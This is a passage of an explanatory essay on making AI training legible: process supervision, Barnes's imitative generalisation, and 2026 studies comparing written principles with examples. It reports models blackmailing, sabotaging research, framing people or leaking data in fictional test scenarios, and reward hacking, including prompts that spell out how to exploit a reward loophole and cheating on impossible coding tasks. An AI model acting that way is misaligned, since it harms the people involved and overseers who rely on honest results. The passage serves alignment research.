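Following written steps may also reduce performance. Ought admits that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it, though the parts may then no longer do what they are labelled as doing. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Ought hopes that process-based systems could prevent this with a rule that rejects changes that make their parts harder to understand. One reader replied that the people running such a system would have little reason to add that rule and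 would be under strong pressure to train for results.

Training on steps that people can check doesn't have to make performance worse, though. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compares feedback on each step of a maths problem with feedback on the final answer only. Feedback on the steps led to significantly better performance, even when judged by final answers. A likely reason is that a wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Maths suits this method because an expert can usually tell whether a step is valid, whereas experts may disagree about every sentence in a negotiation.

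Reading the steps also takes time. An agent that handles 500 tickets a day in eight steps each produces 4,000 steps, and checking them all at 15 seconds a step would take almost 17 hours. The company could check a sample, but it would miss some rare mistakes. It could use another model to read the steps, but then someone would have to check that model.

### Instructions that people choose and a model applies

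Christiano also proposed a way to extract written knowledge from more data than any person could study. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

She uses the example of dog breeds. In a set of labelled photographs, every husky happens to be standing on snow. A second set has no labels, and some of its huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half, and then mislabel the huskies on grass. People would find it far more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Imitative generalisation tries to use that human judgement:

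1. A program proposes written instructions for labelling the photographs.
2. People judge how plausible the instructions are in themselves. A model learns to predict these judgements, so that it can score many more instructions than people could read.
3. People also judge how likely each known label would be if the instructions were correct. A model learns to predict these judgements too.
4. The program searches for the instructions with the best combined score.
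5. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns from them to label the rest.

If z stands for the instructions, x for a photograph and y for its label, step 4 looks for the z that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The prior is the plausibility from step 2, and P is the probability from step 3. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, as it was for the clone's training. Here is an invented case with ten labelled photographs:

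| Instructions | Plausibility | Probability of the right label, per photograph | Product for ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.006 |
| A husky is any dog with white ground under it | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.000006 |
| A husky is a small dog with short legs | 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.000000000001 |

The sensible description and the one about snow fit the photographs equally well. The sensible one scores 1,000 times higher only because people judge it more plausible.

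The winning text is a codified procedure, because one person can read it and another can follow it. It is unusual in that it came neither from interviewing an expert nor from a program that extracted it from a policy that already worked. People label the new photographs by following the text, so it can't misrepresent how those labels were made. People also apply the lesson from dogs on snow to dogs on grass, so the final model only has to imitate their labelling on more photographs of the same kind.

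Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through possible texts is difficult because a program can't improve a sentence by small numerical adjustments, as it can a network's weights. A text containing everything a network knows might also be too long for anyone to use. She suggests that models could help people find the relevant parts, but those models would have to be trustworthy too.

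The biggest problem is that some knowledge may not fit into text. People learn to recognise dogs more easily from examples than from descriptions, and Barnes doubts that anyone could follow written instructions for predicting how proteins fold. With enough data, a bad shortcut also beats a vague description. Suppose people who follow the description of the fluffy dog give the right label a probability of only 90 percent, while the snow rule gives it 99 percent. Each photograph improves the snow rule's relative odds by a factor of 1.1, so it overtakes the description at the 73rd photograph despite starting out 1,000 times less probable. After that, people's sense of what is plausible no longer decides the result, unless somebody finds a better description.

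Barnes would instead replace the text with a neural network plus notes on what its parts detect. A person wouldn't need a written account of how to recognise a pointed ear if a labelled part of the network detected one. But somebody has to check that the labels are right. On the first set of photographs, a snow detector labelled "husky" would perform as well as a real husky detector.

A simpler, related idea is already in use. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes experiments with GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions to earn a higher reward. Any strategy the method finds has to appear in those instructions. When the reward had a loophole, the rewritten instructions described how to exploit it in words people could easily understand. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and kept the legitimate gains.

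People judge these instructions only after the search, whereas in Barnes's scheme human judgement guides the search. Long prompts can also make the important lines hard to find, so the researchers worked on ways to remove lines that are distracting or unhelpful.

### Principles or examples?

Developers can likewise train a model to behave well by showing it examples of good behaviour or by teaching it written principles and the reasons for them. Several experiments from 2026 compare the two methods.

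Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The written explanations determined which value each copy applied to new topics, because the examples alone were consistent with both, just as the taxi driver's log couldn't show whether the toll or the time mattered.

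They then tried the same approach on the fictional company, where the harmful options included leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Their written principles explain how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draw on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training conversations were short and involved no company or tools, so the test was very different.

| Training | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
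|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The models in the last row also had more training, because they read 41 million tokens of documents first. But without the documents, models needed 10 to 60 times as many conversations to reach similar results, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. The documents may therefore greatly reduce how many examples a model needs, without teaching it anything it couldn't learn from examples.

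Kutasov and colleagues ran related tests at Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the results from three fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount, in tokens | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of refusing similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
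| A larger set of those | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The assistant behaves well in all of these examples, so if only its actions mattered, the second and third rows should have had about equally good results. The explanations accompanying the actions seem to account for most of the difference. They were part of the answers, not hidden reasoning. To get them, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways.

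The advice in the last row is the least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. A model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of alignment checks than models trained on the temptations. The advice worked because a model had first rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 percent.

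Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test can also lower the measured rate of bad behaviour without much improving behaviour elsewhere, which makes problems harder to detect. Their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Reasons, more rules or better rewards

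Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons help more than additional rules. They started from the same five rules and either explained the purpose of each or split it into many detailed rules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions did better than the bare rules. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with reasons and to 12 percent with detailed rules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6 percent to 0 with reasons and to 2 percent with detailed rules.

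People who write procedures for agents might take this as a hint to include reasons. An agent that knows why the stolen-account rule exists may apply it to the customer with the strange invoices. Human readers want reasons too; the programmers complained about steps with no clear purpose. But the experiment covered moral rules that the models learned in training, not routing rules in a skill file.

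Like written principles, rewards for good behaviour can generalise. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution in realistic conversations. These conversations made up 5 percent of its training, and a comparison model used the same amount of computing on ordinary tasks. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

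In another run, all the rewarded conversations were about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including some outside health. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

These results count against the idea that a model must study principles to behave well in new situations. But the training also used written criteria for what a good answer in each conversation should do and avoid, and these guided the reward. The study didn't compare this method with training on documents about principles, so it is unclear which generalises further for the same effort.

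A third approach is to train a model to reason about whatever principles it receives. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that this skill extended to medical and financial principles not used in training. A hospital could then change its principles without retraining the model, and an auditor could read the model's reasoning about them. The auditor would also need to check that reasoning against what the model does, because a model can cite a principle without following it.

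When developers train principles into a model, people can read the public document but not the version the model has learned. Kutasov and colleagues found some encouraging signs that the two are connected, since models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor can use the constitution to decide what to test, but has to look at the model's behaviour to find out how much of the constitution it has adopted.
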